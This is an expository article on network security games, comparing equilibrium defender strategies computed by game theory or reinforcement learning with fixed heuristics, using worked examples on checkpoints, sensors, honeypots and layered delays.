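# Reinforcement learning in network security games: equilibrium strategies compared with fixed heuristics

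## Attackers, defenders and networks as a game

A network security game is a mathematical model of a contest on a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). An attacker tries to reach or compromise certain nodes, and a defender with limited resources tries to prevent this. The nodes may be road junctions in a city or machines in a company's computer network. Solving the game means finding a strategy for each side that still works well when the other side responds to it. The defender's strategy usually involves some randomness.

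The usual alternative is a fixed heuristic, a rule written in advance, such as scanning every machine once a week. Fixed heuristics take little computation and are easy to explain, but they are also easy to anticipate. Exact solution methods run out of memory on large games, but reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, can approximate the solutions. This lets researchers compare the approximate solutions with fixed heuristics on larger networks, although the result depends heavily on which game they choose and what they count as a heuristic.

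### The basic game

After the 2008 Mumbai attacks, the city's police began scheduling a limited number of inspection checkpoints on its roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models this scheduling problem as a game. The attacker starts at one of several source nodes, such as a landing spot on the coast, and travels along a path to one of several targets, such as the airport. The defender places k checkpoints on edges. If the path crosses a checkpoint, the attack fails and both sides score zero. Otherwise, the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount. Both sides know the map, the target values and the number of checkpoints.

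Those checkpoints are fixed, and the game does not model time. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, used a version in which both sides move. The attacker has T time steps to get from a start node to a target. The defender controls m resources, such as police units, and at each step every resource moves to a neighbouring node at the same time as the attacker moves. The defender scores 1 if a resource meets the attacker at a node before the attacker reaches a target, or if time runs out, and 0 otherwise. The defender can track the attacker's position throughout, for example by GPS, but the attacker sees only the resources' starting positions.

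Even small graphs produce very large games. Jain and colleagues counted about two billion ways to place five checkpoints on a graph of 20 nodes with an edge between every pair, and 6.6 × 10¹⁸ attack paths. The game is harder still if the defender's resources can move. Four resources on a graph of 100 nodes have 100 million joint positions, and the defender must choose again at every step.

### From roads to computers

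In a computer network, the nodes are usually individual machines, called hosts, and an edge means that an intruder who controls one host can get into the next. In *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks*, Sayed, Anwar and colleagues (2023) draw an edge where an intruder can exploit a vulnerability over an open connection. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) draw edges for communication, authentication or trust between devices.

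The defender's resources vary more from game to game than the map does. In the game of Sayed and colleagues, they are honeypots, which are decoys that look like real systems. The defender places a limited number of them along edges, and placing each one subtracts from its reward. The attacker picks a path from an entry node to a target. Their example has seven nodes and two targets, with three paths to one target and one to the other. It models a mobile military network whose units may move out of contact. If two particular nodes leave, the three paths are reduced to two, and a honeypot placed for the old map may be on a path that no longer exists.

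*Catch Me if You Can* (2023) sets a similar game in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in an organisation. The attacker starts at an entry node and tries to gain domain administrator rights, but the attack ends if the attacker touches a honeypot. Some edges represent login sessions, so they switch on and off. The model has a "simple" attacker, who takes the shortest path and cannot tell a honeypot from a real node, and a "competent" one, who detects every honeypot. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) restates the game and calls placing a honeypot on a node "blocking", although the node stays in the graph.

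Other models do not use a single path. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates enterprise networks. The attacker probes for unknown machines and launches exploits against known ones, while the defender can scan for anomalies, clean a machine, restore the network from a saved state, upgrade software or block edges. Working time is the scarce resource, because a machine under repair does no useful work.

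These games differ in what the players choose. In path games, such as the checkpoint and honeypot games, the attacker chooses a route and the defender chooses where to intercept it. In enterprise games, such as CyGym, each side chooses a long sequence of actions on hosts.

In a timing game, the players choose only when to act. The standard example is FlipIt, in which two players compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a computer. Either player can seize it at any moment, but each move deducts points from that player's score, and neither automatically learns that the other has moved. Suppose a company changes a password every 30 days. An intruder who has worked out the schedule steals the new password just after each change and keeps access for nearly the whole month. *QFlip* (2019), which applies reinforcement learning to FlipIt, identifies this as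 the optimal strategy against a periodic player when the opponent can learn when that player last moved. Randomizing the intervals between changes makes the next change harder to predict.

Some models fit more than one category. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the attacker advances along paths while the defender is inactive, and the defender intervenes at random times.

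### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A small game from Jain and colleagues illustrates most of the vocabulary. Three parallel roads lead from the start to target A, which is worth 1 to the attacker. A fourth road leads from A to target B, which is worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a player has observed to its next action. In this game, players observe nothing before choosing, so a defender's policy is just a placement, such as one checkpoint on the road to B and one on the first road to A. In a longer game, a policy has to cover every situation the player might meet. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, count such a complete policy as one strategy, even when it is a neural network that controls all the defender's actions for months of simulated time.

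A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given opponent strategy. Against the placement just described, the attacker's best response is to take one of the two open roads to A and collect 1. If the defender instead puts both checkpoints on roads to A, the best response is to take the third road, continue to B and collect 2. So the defender loses at least 1 with any placement that the attacker can predict.

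A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over strategies, from which the player draws one to play. The defender has six possible placements. The solution gives probability 2/9 to each of the three that put both checkpoints before A, and 1/9 to each of the three that cover the road to B. An attacker heading for A now gets through with probability 4/9, and one heading for B gets through with probability 2/9 but wins twice as much. The attacker's expected gain is 4/9 for either target, less than half of what the attacker could gain against the best predictable placement.

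A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In this game's equilibrium, the attacker heads for A with probability 2/3 and for B with probability 1/3, picking one of the three roads at random. Every placement then gives the defender an average loss of 4/9, so the defender has no reason to switch, and neither does the attacker.

*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues define it as the most that either player could gain by changing only its own strategy, so an exact equilibrium has exploitability zero. Suppose the defender plays all six placements equally often while the attacker keeps to its equilibrium strategy. The attacker still averages 4/9, but it would average 1/2 by always heading for A. The difference, 1/18, is the exploitability of that pair.

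On a large network nobody can check every possible deviation. Xue and colleagues therefore train a new attacker against the finished defender and report the defender's average score against it as an approximate worst case. A stronger attacker might have lowered that score further, so such figures tend to overstate the defender's worst-case performance.

### Who moves first, who pays and who sees what

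Police patrols and company security policies are often visible to the people they are meant to stop. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* models this situation. The defender commits to a strategy, usually a mixed one, and the attacker observes the probabilities and responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) uses a small abstract game to show why the order of moves can matter. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

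| | Column player chooses c | Column player chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row player chooses b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player always does better with a, the column player answers with c, and the row player earns 1. If the row player commits in advance to playing a and b half the time each, the column player does equally well with c or d. The usual convention is that the column player breaks ties in the row player's favour, so the column player picks d and the row player earns 2.5.

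Commitment also changes what each side has to know. A defender who computes a Stackelberg strategy needs to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only needs to observe the defender. In the simultaneous game, the attacker also has to know the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice. Two systems in real use, one for checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and one for US air marshals, use the Stackelberg model.

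The order of moves does not matter in a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The checkpoint game is zero-sum, so the Nash and Stackelberg approaches give the same defender strategies. These strategies also guarantee the defender a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does.

Many security problems are *general-sum*, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Both sides may be better off if the attacker gives up on a sensitive, well-guarded target and attacks an unguarded one that matters little to the defender. CyGym is general-sum because the defender loses 0.5 points for a scan and 1 point for an upgrade, and the attacker does not gain those points. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), however, model the contest on an enterprise network as zero-sum, so two papers on similar networks may be about different kinds of game.

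*Partial observability* means that a player sees only part of the true state. The defender in CyGym sees how each machine is configured and how unusual its traffic looks, but not which machines the attacker holds. The attacker knows which machines it holds and has to probe to learn about the rest. A partially observable game that is played over time and includes chance events is a *partially observable stochastic game*. It is defined by the possible states, each side's actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and what each side observes. In the stealthy intrusion game described earlier, the defender handles the hidden attacker more simply, by planning against a cohort of imaginary attackers starting from every possible node.

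### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the learner is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative, after which the state changes, partly by chance. The aim is a policy that earns the most reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A *value function* estimates how much reward lies ahead. In the common form Q(s, a), it is the total the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

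Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, P is the probability of arriving in state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Large problems have too many states to list, so a neural network estimates Q from experience. The equation doesn't include an opponent, but if the attacker keeps a fixed strategy, the attacker's moves become part of the environment's randomness. The defender then faces an ordinary learning problem, whose solution is an approximate best response to that strategy. Training methods for games repeat this step for both sides.

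### Fixed heuristics and three different comparisons

A fixed heuristic is a hand-written rule that does not change in response to the opponent. In CyGym, Lanier and Vorobeychik test one that scans every 7 days and resets the whole network every 30. Xue and colleagues use a uniform rule, which picks at random among the legal moves, and a greedy rule, which sends every resource along the shortest path to the attacker's current position. The greedy rule does react to where the attacker is, but an attacker who has learned the rule can predict the defender's moves. Many organisations already automate their response with fixed playbooks that isolate or rebuild a machine whenever a known warning sign appears.

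When a study reports that a trained defender beat a heuristic, the two may differ in three separate respects:

- whether a learning algorithm or a person produced the strategy;
- whether the strategy is randomised or deterministic;
- whether the defender trained against an opponent that adapted or against a fixed one.

The defenders below combine these features in different ways. KEEP is a learned defender for CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used benchmark for automated network defence. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*.

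| Defender | Where the strategy comes from | Randomised | Opponent it was prepared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint solution of Jain and colleagues | Exact computation | Yes | Best-responding attacker |
| Trained defender of Xue and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Attacker that learns alongside it |
| Uniform rule | A person | Yes | None |
| Greedy rule | A person | No | None |
| Scan and reset schedule in CyGym | A person | No | None |
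| KEEP | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Scripted attacker |

The checkpoint solution involves no learning at all, so the merits of equilibrium strategies are a separate matter from the merits of reinforcement learning.

Results from Xue and colleagues show why the choice of fixed heuristic matters. On an artificial road grid with 70 time steps, their trained defender stopped a purpose-trained attacker 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the uniform rule, which moves at random, and 0% for the greedy rule. The uniform rule thus closes about 40% of the gap between the greedy rule and the trained defender. With 300 time steps, the trained defender scored 8.3% and the uniform rule 6.8%, with overlapping margins of error, while the greedy rule again scored 0%. The two hand-written rules differ in more than randomness, so this is only a rough way to split the credit. Still, a study that included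 only the greedy rule would have credited learning with much that a random rule also achieves.

The choice of training opponent also matters, because a defender that learns a best response to one attacker may do worse against another than the equilibrium strategy would. In the game with targets A and B, suppose a defender trains only against an attacker who always goes for B. It will learn to keep a checkpoint on the road to B, and it will never lose to that attacker. But an attacker free to choose its target can stop at A instead, using a road that the other checkpoint leaves open, and collect 1 every time. The equilibrium strategy gives up only 4/9 on average.

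Rice and colleagues tested two learned defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against the standard scripted attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 and against a harsher script of their own. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843, so both lost roughly six times as many points. Any defender's score would probably drop somewhat, because the harsher attacker takes full control of machines sooner and spends more of its time on the actions that lower the defender's score. Neither script learns from the defender, so the scores don't show how either system would perform against an attacker that does.

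## What theory guarantees an equilibrium defender

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy limits the damage any attacker can do. This follows from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. However, the strategy can do worse against weak attackers than one tailored to them, and the limit holds on the real network only if the game describes that network correctly.

### The minimax theorem

The theorem covers zero-sum games in which each side has a finite list of strategies. The defender picks a mixed strategy x and the attacker picks a mixed strategy y, and L(x, y) is the expected loss. In the notation used here, the theorem as set out by von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, is:

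min over x of [max over y of L(x, y)] = v = max over y of [min over x of L(x, y)]

On the left, the defender chooses probabilities first and the attacker responds as well as possible. On the right, the attacker goes first. Both orders give the same number v, called the *value* of the game. A defender who plays the minimising x therefore loses at most v on average, whatever the attacker does. No defender can guarantee a smaller loss, because the attacker has a strategy that gains at least v on average against any defender strategy.

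The limit holds even if the attacker knows the defender's probabilities, as long as the attacker doesn't know which strategy the defender has drawn. It applies to the average loss, so the defender can lose much more than v on a single unlucky draw.

A linear program finds the minimising strategy by choosing the probabilities that make v as small as possible, subject to the condition that none of the attacker's pure strategies gains more than v. Mixed attacks need no separate check because the gain from a mixed attack is an average of the gains from its pure strategies. Each attack path adds a condition, so large networks have too many to write down.

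### One sensor and three routes

Three routes lead to assets worth 10, 6 and 3. The defender has one sensor, which always stops an attack on the route it guards. If the attacker takes another route, the defender loses the value of the asset at its end. If the defender guards the routes with probabilities c₁, c₂ and c₃, the attacker gains on average 10(1 − c₁) from attacking the first route, 6(1 − c₂) from the second and 3(1 − c₃) from the third.

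At the optimum, the attacker does equally well on every route worth attacking. If one route gave the attacker a higher expected gain than the others, the defender could lower the worst case by moving some probability to it. Suppose only the first two routes are worth guarding. Then 10(1 − c₁) = 6(1 − c₂) and c₁ + c₂ = 1, which gives c₁ = 0.625, c₂ = 0.375 and a loss of 3.75. The third asset is worth only 3, so an attacker gains less there even when it is unguarded, which confirms the assumption.

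| How the defender places the sensor | Loss if route 1 is the target | Loss if route 2 is the target | Loss if route 3 is the target | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on route 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Each route equally often | 6.67 | 4 | 2 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to value | 4.74 | 4.11 | 2.53 | 4.74 |
| Equilibrium | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 3.75 |

The attacker's strategy confirms that 3.75 is the value of the game. An attacker who takes the first route with probability 0.375 and the second with probability 0.625 gains 3.75 on average if the sensor is on either of them, and 7.5 if it is on the third. So no sensor placement, random or fixed, can bring the expected loss against this attacker below 3.75. The attacker targets the less valuable of the two assets more often because the defender guards the other more heavily.

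Double oracle, an algorithm that begins with a few strategies and keeps adding best responses, reaches the same solution.

Randomness alone is not enough to protect the defender. A defender who guards each route with equal probability loses more in the worst case than one who never moves the sensor, because the most valuable asset is left unguarded two thirds of the time.

### The price of caution

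Suppose the attacker always takes the first route, perhaps because it follows a fixed script. A defender who always guards that route loses nothing. The equilibrium defender still leaves it open with probability 0.375 and loses 3.75 on average. It has the same average loss against any attacker who uses only the first two routes, however the attacker chooses between them. The loss drops only when the attacker makes the mistake of using the third route.

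Let q be the probability that the attacker always takes the first route, and suppose that otherwise the attacker knows the defender's strategy and responds optimally. Always guarding the first route then gives an average loss of 6(1 − q), while the equilibrium strategy gives 3.75 in either case. Giving up the equilibrium's guarantee to guard only the first route is therefore the best choice when q is above 0.375, and keeping the equilibrium is best when q is lower. No compromise between the two strategies does better than both.

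An attacker who has taken the first route for months may be following a habit or may have had no reason to change, and past behaviour may not show which. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments, because a fixed rule can beat an equilibrium strategy in a test against a scripted attacker without contradicting the theory.

### When a simpler rule is good enough

With three sensors, the defender covers every route and loses nothing, so there is no reason to randomise. With two sensors, randomising still reduces the defender's loss from 3 to 1.67. The best fixed placement covers the first two routes, while the equilibrium strategy covers the three routes with probabilities of about 0.83, 0.72 and 0.44.

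A fixed placement can also be optimal when one target dominates the rest. Suppose the single sensor stops only three attacks in ten. Even with the sensor on it, the first route is then worth 7 to the attacker, more than any other route, so the defender does best by always guarding it.

Games in which players take turns and see everything, such as chess, also have optimal strategies that use no randomness. Those strategies respond to each move, unlike a weekly scan. But in most network security games, at least one player lacks some information or both sides move at once.

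Some simple random rules do well too. If all the targets are interchangeable, choosing uniformly is optimal. In the three-route game, the proportional rule loses 4.74, about a quarter more than the equilibrium, only because it spends 3/19 of the sensor's time on the third route. The same rule applied to just the first two routes gives the equilibrium probabilities, 10/16 and 6/16. A defender who rolled a die, guarding the first route on 1 to 4 and the second on 5 or 6, would have a worst-case loss of 4.

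Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that something similar works in every finite zero-sum game. The defender can write down a list of k pure strategies, possibly with repeats, and pick one uniformly at random. If the attacker has N pure strategies, some list of length

k ≥ ln(N) / 2ε²

keeps the worst-case loss within ε of the value, where ε is a fraction of the range between the smallest and largest payoffs. The required length grows only with the logarithm of N. In the checkpoint game described earlier, with 6.6 × 10¹⁸ attack paths, 2,167 placements out of about two billion are enough for an error of at most 10% of the range.

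The proof works by sampling the list from an optimal mixed strategy, so it shows that a good short list exists but doesn't give an easy way to find one. Someone still has to solve the game, at least approximately, or choose a good list by luck. The finished defence, however, can be a short table and a random number generator, with no neural network to run.

### Where the guarantee weakens

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not be opposite, so limiting the attacker's gain is different from limiting the defender's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker gains 1 from any unguarded target and nothing from a guarded one. The defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and 0 otherwise.

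Guarding each target a third of the time holds the attacker's average gain to 2/3, the lowest possible. But if the attacker always chooses the first target, the defender earns an average of only 1/3. Guarding the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 would guarantee the defender an average of 6/11.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the Nash equilibrium defence is the one that minimises the attacker's gain, which here means guarding all three targets equally. An attacker facing this defence gains the same from every target, so could pick the first without losing anything. Their result covers games in which the attacker hits one target, the payoffs depend only on whether that target is guarded, and guarding it always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

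Many general-sum games have several equilibria. If the defender prepares for one while the attacker plays another, their strategies may not form an equilibrium together. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this can't happen in the class of games they study. They replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum, and prove that the defender's equilibrium strategies stay the same. Any of these strategies therefore forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's equilibrium strategies.

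This also means that the defender can compute an equilibrium strategy from the attacker's payoffs alone. The defender's own payoff can still vary between equilibria. In one of their games, the only equilibrium defence is to always guard the first target, and the defender earns 1 or 2/3 depending on which equilibrium strategy the attacker uses.

When the attacker can observe the defender's strategy before acting, the defender's best choice is a Stackelberg strategy. In a general-sum game, this may differ from its Nash strategy, as in the small abstract game described earlier. Korzhyk and colleagues find that if a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of that set, every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender need not choose between them. A single sensor on one route and the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport both meet this condition.

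Air marshals do not meet this condition because they have to fly complete tours. In an artificial example with one patrol that must cover targets in pairs, the defender earns 9.5 by committing to an even split between the pairs, but −2 in the Nash equilibrium. In randomly generated games, the commitment and Nash strategies very rarely disagreed in this way.

They became common once the attacker could hit several targets at once, a natural assumption for a computer intrusion. In one example, the defender loses 11 if a sensitive target is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded. There are also two ordinary targets, and the defender loses 3 for each one attacked unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker hits two of the three targets. A guard barely reduces the damage at the sensitive target, so in the Nash equilibrium the defender never puts one there. If the attacker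 can see the defender's strategy, a guard there deters attacks, and the best commitment protects the sensitive target two thirds of the time. The defender's average loss is then 5, compared with 12.5 in the Nash equilibrium.

Randomisation can help against an intruder who knows only the probabilities, but it is worthless if the intruder can locate the sensor before choosing a route. In the three-route game, the defender's best option is then to leave the sensor on the first route and lose 6.

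An equilibrium strategy computed for the wrong game can do worse than a crude rule, because it can leave a route unguarded when the model undervalues the asset there. Suppose the third asset is really worth 8, but the defender has entered 3. The computed strategy never guards that route, so an attacker who knows the true value gains 8. Guarding the routes equally often would have lost at most 6.67. Omitting a route from the map is worse still, since no strategy computed from that map will guard it.

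One remedy is to give the defender a probability distribution over possible attackers with different payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the known exact algorithms for such games are practical only for small instances. Estimating payoffs by simulation introduces a further error, which must be added to any bound on the loss.

### Attack graphs that need no reinforcement learning

Security software often slows intruders without fully blocking them. For example, a login page may impose a delay after each attempt and lock the account after several failures. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) studies a game about how to distribute such delays. Several parallel chains of controls, such as firewalls and password checks, lead to one target, and the attacker must get through every control in at least one chain. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack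 Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends the results to any graph built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side, so routes can split and rejoin.

Each control e has a length ℓₑ, the time one attempt takes. The chance of success stays the same or falls with every failure, and the control locks the attacker out after a set number of failures. The defender takes these lockout limits as given and chooses the lengths, whose total is fixed because delays also burden legitimate users. The attacker can switch between available controls after every attempt. The game is zero-sum, and a successful attack that takes total time T earns the attacker exp(−λT), where a larger λ means delay hurts the attacker more. An unsuccessful attack earns nothing.

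#### Why a fixed allocation is optimal

If the attacker's policy is fixed, T in any run is the number of attempts on each control times that control's length, summed over all controls, so exp(−λT) is a convex function of the lengths (its graph curves upwards). Averaging over runs keeps it convex. The attacker then picks the best policy, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. Any local minimum of the defender's problem is therefore a global minimum, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a worse solution.

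Convexity also means the defender does not need to randomize. Always using the average of several allocations does at least as well as switching between them at random. The defender can use the average because delay, unlike a sensor that must be on one route or another, can be divided as finely as necessary. The equilibrium defence in this game is therefore a fixed allocation, though calculating it requires accounting for the attacker's response.

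#### How to compute the attacker's best policy

A direct calculation would have to cover every combination of failures across the network. With 100 chains of three controls, Ling and colleagues put the number of combinations at roughly 15¹⁰⁰. To avoid this calculation, they use the Gittins index, which comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options and an option's state changes only when it is played. The index assigns each available control a single number, and the best policy is always to attempt the control with the highest number.

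The index is the price at which the attacker would be willing to abandon that line of attack. For a control that leads straight to the target and whose next attempt succeeds with probability p, it equals

βp / (1 − β(1 − p)), where β = exp(−λℓ)

In an example with two such controls, each of length 1, and λ = 1, the first attempt on control A succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. Control B allows one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.7. The indices are 0.318 for the first attempt on A, 0.289 for B and 0.259 for the second attempt on A. So the attacker starts with A, switches to B if that attempt fails, and returns to A if the attempt on B also fails.

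If more controls lie behind the one under attack, its index also depends on the value of getting through them. Tan and colleagues show that the index does not depend on the state of controls on alternative branches. Their algorithm works up from individual controls to the whole graph, summarising the value of each part, then works back down to calculate each control's index. Its running time grows with the total number of permitted attempts multiplied by the graph's nesting depth.

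In each round, the defender finds the attacker's best policy against the current allocation of time across controls, then shifts time towards the controls where extra delay would reduce the attacker's gain most. The average of the allocations converges to the optimum, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

Tan and colleagues computed the indices for every test network in under 15 seconds, while a standard solver finished none of them in 15 minutes. Optimising the defence for networks of 11 to 600 controls took between 11 and 161 minutes on eight processor cores.

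#### What it costs to assume a simpler attacker

Because the best attacker can be computed, researchers can measure what happens when a defender plans for a weaker one. Ling and colleagues optimised a defence against a greedy attacker, who always attempts the control with the best immediate prospects, and then tested it against the best attacker. With five chains and λ = 2, the defender would have expected the attacker to earn 0.15, but the best attacker earned 0.51. The best attacker earned 0.27 against a defence designed for it.

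Across 15 combinations of network size and λ, with controls whose success probability falls exponentially after each failure, the best attacker earned 1.2 to 2.6 times as much against the defence optimised for a greedy attacker as against the minimax defence. Part of this gap may come from the optimiser, since the problem need not be convex when the attacker is greedy. With five chains and λ = 10, the greedy attacker earned 0.034 against the defence optimised for it, but no attacker could earn more than 0.023 against the minimax defence, so a better defence against the greedy attacker existed.

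The mistake can be arbitrarily bad. *How Deep Is Your Defense-in-Depth?* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with k chains of controls, all but one of which end in a control that nobody can pass. The first controls in the dead-end chains look slightly easier, so a greedy attacker tries them. A defender who expects this spends most of the budget on slowing those attempts. The best attacker ignores the dead ends and attacks the one useful control, which has received less than 1/k of the budget.

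Errors in the graph can mislead the defender in the same way. Tan and colleagues describe an attacker who can either take a slow but certain route or first break through a shared control that opens 20 quick, unreliable options. A defender who models the second choice as 20 separate chains, each with its own copy of the shared control, would conclude that the slow route is the attacker's best and earns 0.0821. On the true graph, the attacker can earn 0.1769. In tests by Ling and colleagues, small errors in the success probabilities did much less harm than assuming a greedy attacker did.

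None of these calculations uses reinforcement learning. For comparison, in *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model*, Wong alternated between training an attacker and a defender on a 30-node network. The game was different: the defender reinforces nodes, and the attacker then disables others. Wong reports that reaching an equilibrium reliably was still a problem and depended on the initial training settings, an uncertainty that an exact method avoids where one exists.

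Exact methods depend on special structure that small changes to the game can remove. If some parts of the graph require the attacker to complete *all* of several parallel branches, finding the best attack becomes NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The defender in these games also sets the delays once and then does nothing during the attack. In an enterprise game such as CyGym, the defender keeps acting for months on partial information, and the index method does not apply.

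## How attacker and defender policies are trained against each other

When a game is too large or irregular to solve exactly, researchers train policies for both sides in simulated play. The training methods differ mainly in which opponent each side practises against. This choice affects whether training approaches an equilibrium, cycles through the same strategies, or produces a defender that can beat only one attacker.

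### A fixed opponent

When the attacker's policy is fixed, the defender faces an ordinary learning problem. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that any reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a best response. The same holds if the attacker plays a mixed strategy. The simulator then draws one attacker policy at the start of each run, and the defender learns to do well on average over the draws.

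At least one best response to a fixed opponent is always deterministic, because mixing several actions cannot beat the best of them. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore produce an exploitable policy, even when that opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. In the three-route game, always guarding the first route does as well against the equilibrium attacker as any other defence. Training may stop at this policy, although an attacker who notices the pattern can gain 6 every time.

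Hammar and Stadler (2020) saw this tendency on a four-node network in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*. In each round, the attacker scans or attacks a node, and the defender strengthens a node's defences or its ability to detect attacks. Against a hand-written attacker, the trained defender converged on a mostly deterministic policy. It hardened the most valuable node, patched weak points, and used the attacker's predictable pattern to defend the node likely to be attacked next.

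### Both sides learning at once

In self-play, each side learns against current or past versions of the other. The simplest form is independent learning, in which each player treats its opponent as part of the environment. Because the opponent is also changing, the best response keeps changing too, and the usual convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning no longer apply. Lanctot and colleagues also found that policies trained this way can overfit to each other and do badly against opponents not seen in training.

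Play can cycle in a version of the three-route game with only the first two routes. Suppose the sensor is on route 1 with probability 0.8, and the attacker chooses each route half the time. Both players gradually shift probability towards whichever route currently works better for them.

1. Route 2 earns the attacker 4.8 on average and route 1 only 2, so the attacker moves towards route 2. The defender still does better on route 1 and guards it even more.
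2. Once the attacker takes route 1 with probability below 0.375, the defender does better by guarding route 2 and starts to shift the sensor there.
3. Once the sensor is on route 1 with probability below 0.625, the attacker does better on route 1 and starts to return.
4. Once the attacker takes route 1 with probability above 0.375, the defender follows it back, and the cycle begins again.

The players circle the equilibrium without settling on it. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that this happens in zero-sum games under a broad family of gradual learning rules, even when the two players use different rules from the family. From almost any starting point, play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began.

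Hammar and Stadler also trained both sides together, using the same algorithm and five random seeds for each of three scenarios. To reduce overfitting, they kept a pool of past policies and drew some training opponents from it. In two scenarios the attacker's win rate stabilised after about 1,000 training iterations. In the third, where every node was weakly defended, it oscillated with growing amplitude. Unlike the earlier policies, the ones that converged gave several actions a substantial probability in the same situation.

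Although the current policies cycle, their long-run averages can still approach an equilibrium as long as the game stays the same. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) gives counterexamples in which the payoffs change on a repeating schedule, as they might on a network that is busy by day and quiet at night. The average strategies can then fail to approach the equilibrium, even if every game in the schedule has the same one.

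### Iterated best response

Another approach is to train the attacker and defender in turns. One side trains until it has a best response to the opponent's latest policy, then the other side does the same. Each turn is an ordinary learning problem because the opponent's policy doesn't change during it.

In the three-route game, this approach never converges. If the sensor starts on route 1, the attacker responds with route 2. The defender moves the sensor to route 2, the attacker switches to route 1, and the defender moves the sensor back. Averaging the defender's policies doesn't produce an equilibrium strategy either, because the average guards each of the first two routes half the time. An attacker on route 1 then gains 5, above the game's value of 3.75.

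In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) note that iterated best response converges in finite two-player zero-sum games where both players see everything. Their experiments suggest that it generally fails to converge when information is hidden, as it is in most network security games.

### Fictitious play

George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has used each strategy so far and plays the best response to those frequencies.

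Suppose that in the first round of the three-route game, the defender guards route 1 and the attacker takes it. The attacker switches to route 2 in the second round. The defender switches to route 2 only in the fourth, when two past attacks on its asset, worth 6, outweigh one on route 1's asset, worth 10. The table shows how the averages change if both players break ties in favour of the lower-numbered route.

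| Rounds played | Defender's average on routes 1 and 2 | Most an attacker can gain against it | Attacker's average on routes 1 and 2 | Least a defender can lose against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.60, 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.66, 0.34 | 3.96 | 0.35, 0.65 | 3.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.626, 0.374 | 3.76 | 0.40, 0.60 | 3.60 |

The value of the game always lies between the two limits, and the gap between them falls from 1.60 to 0.46 and then to 0.16. Neither player ever uses the third route.

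Only the average of the choices is close to equilibrium; the individual choices do not converge. Between rounds 793 and 894, the defender guards route 1 every time, so an attacker who noticed this could gain 6 per round. To use the average, the defender must draw a route at random, with each route's average frequency as its probability.

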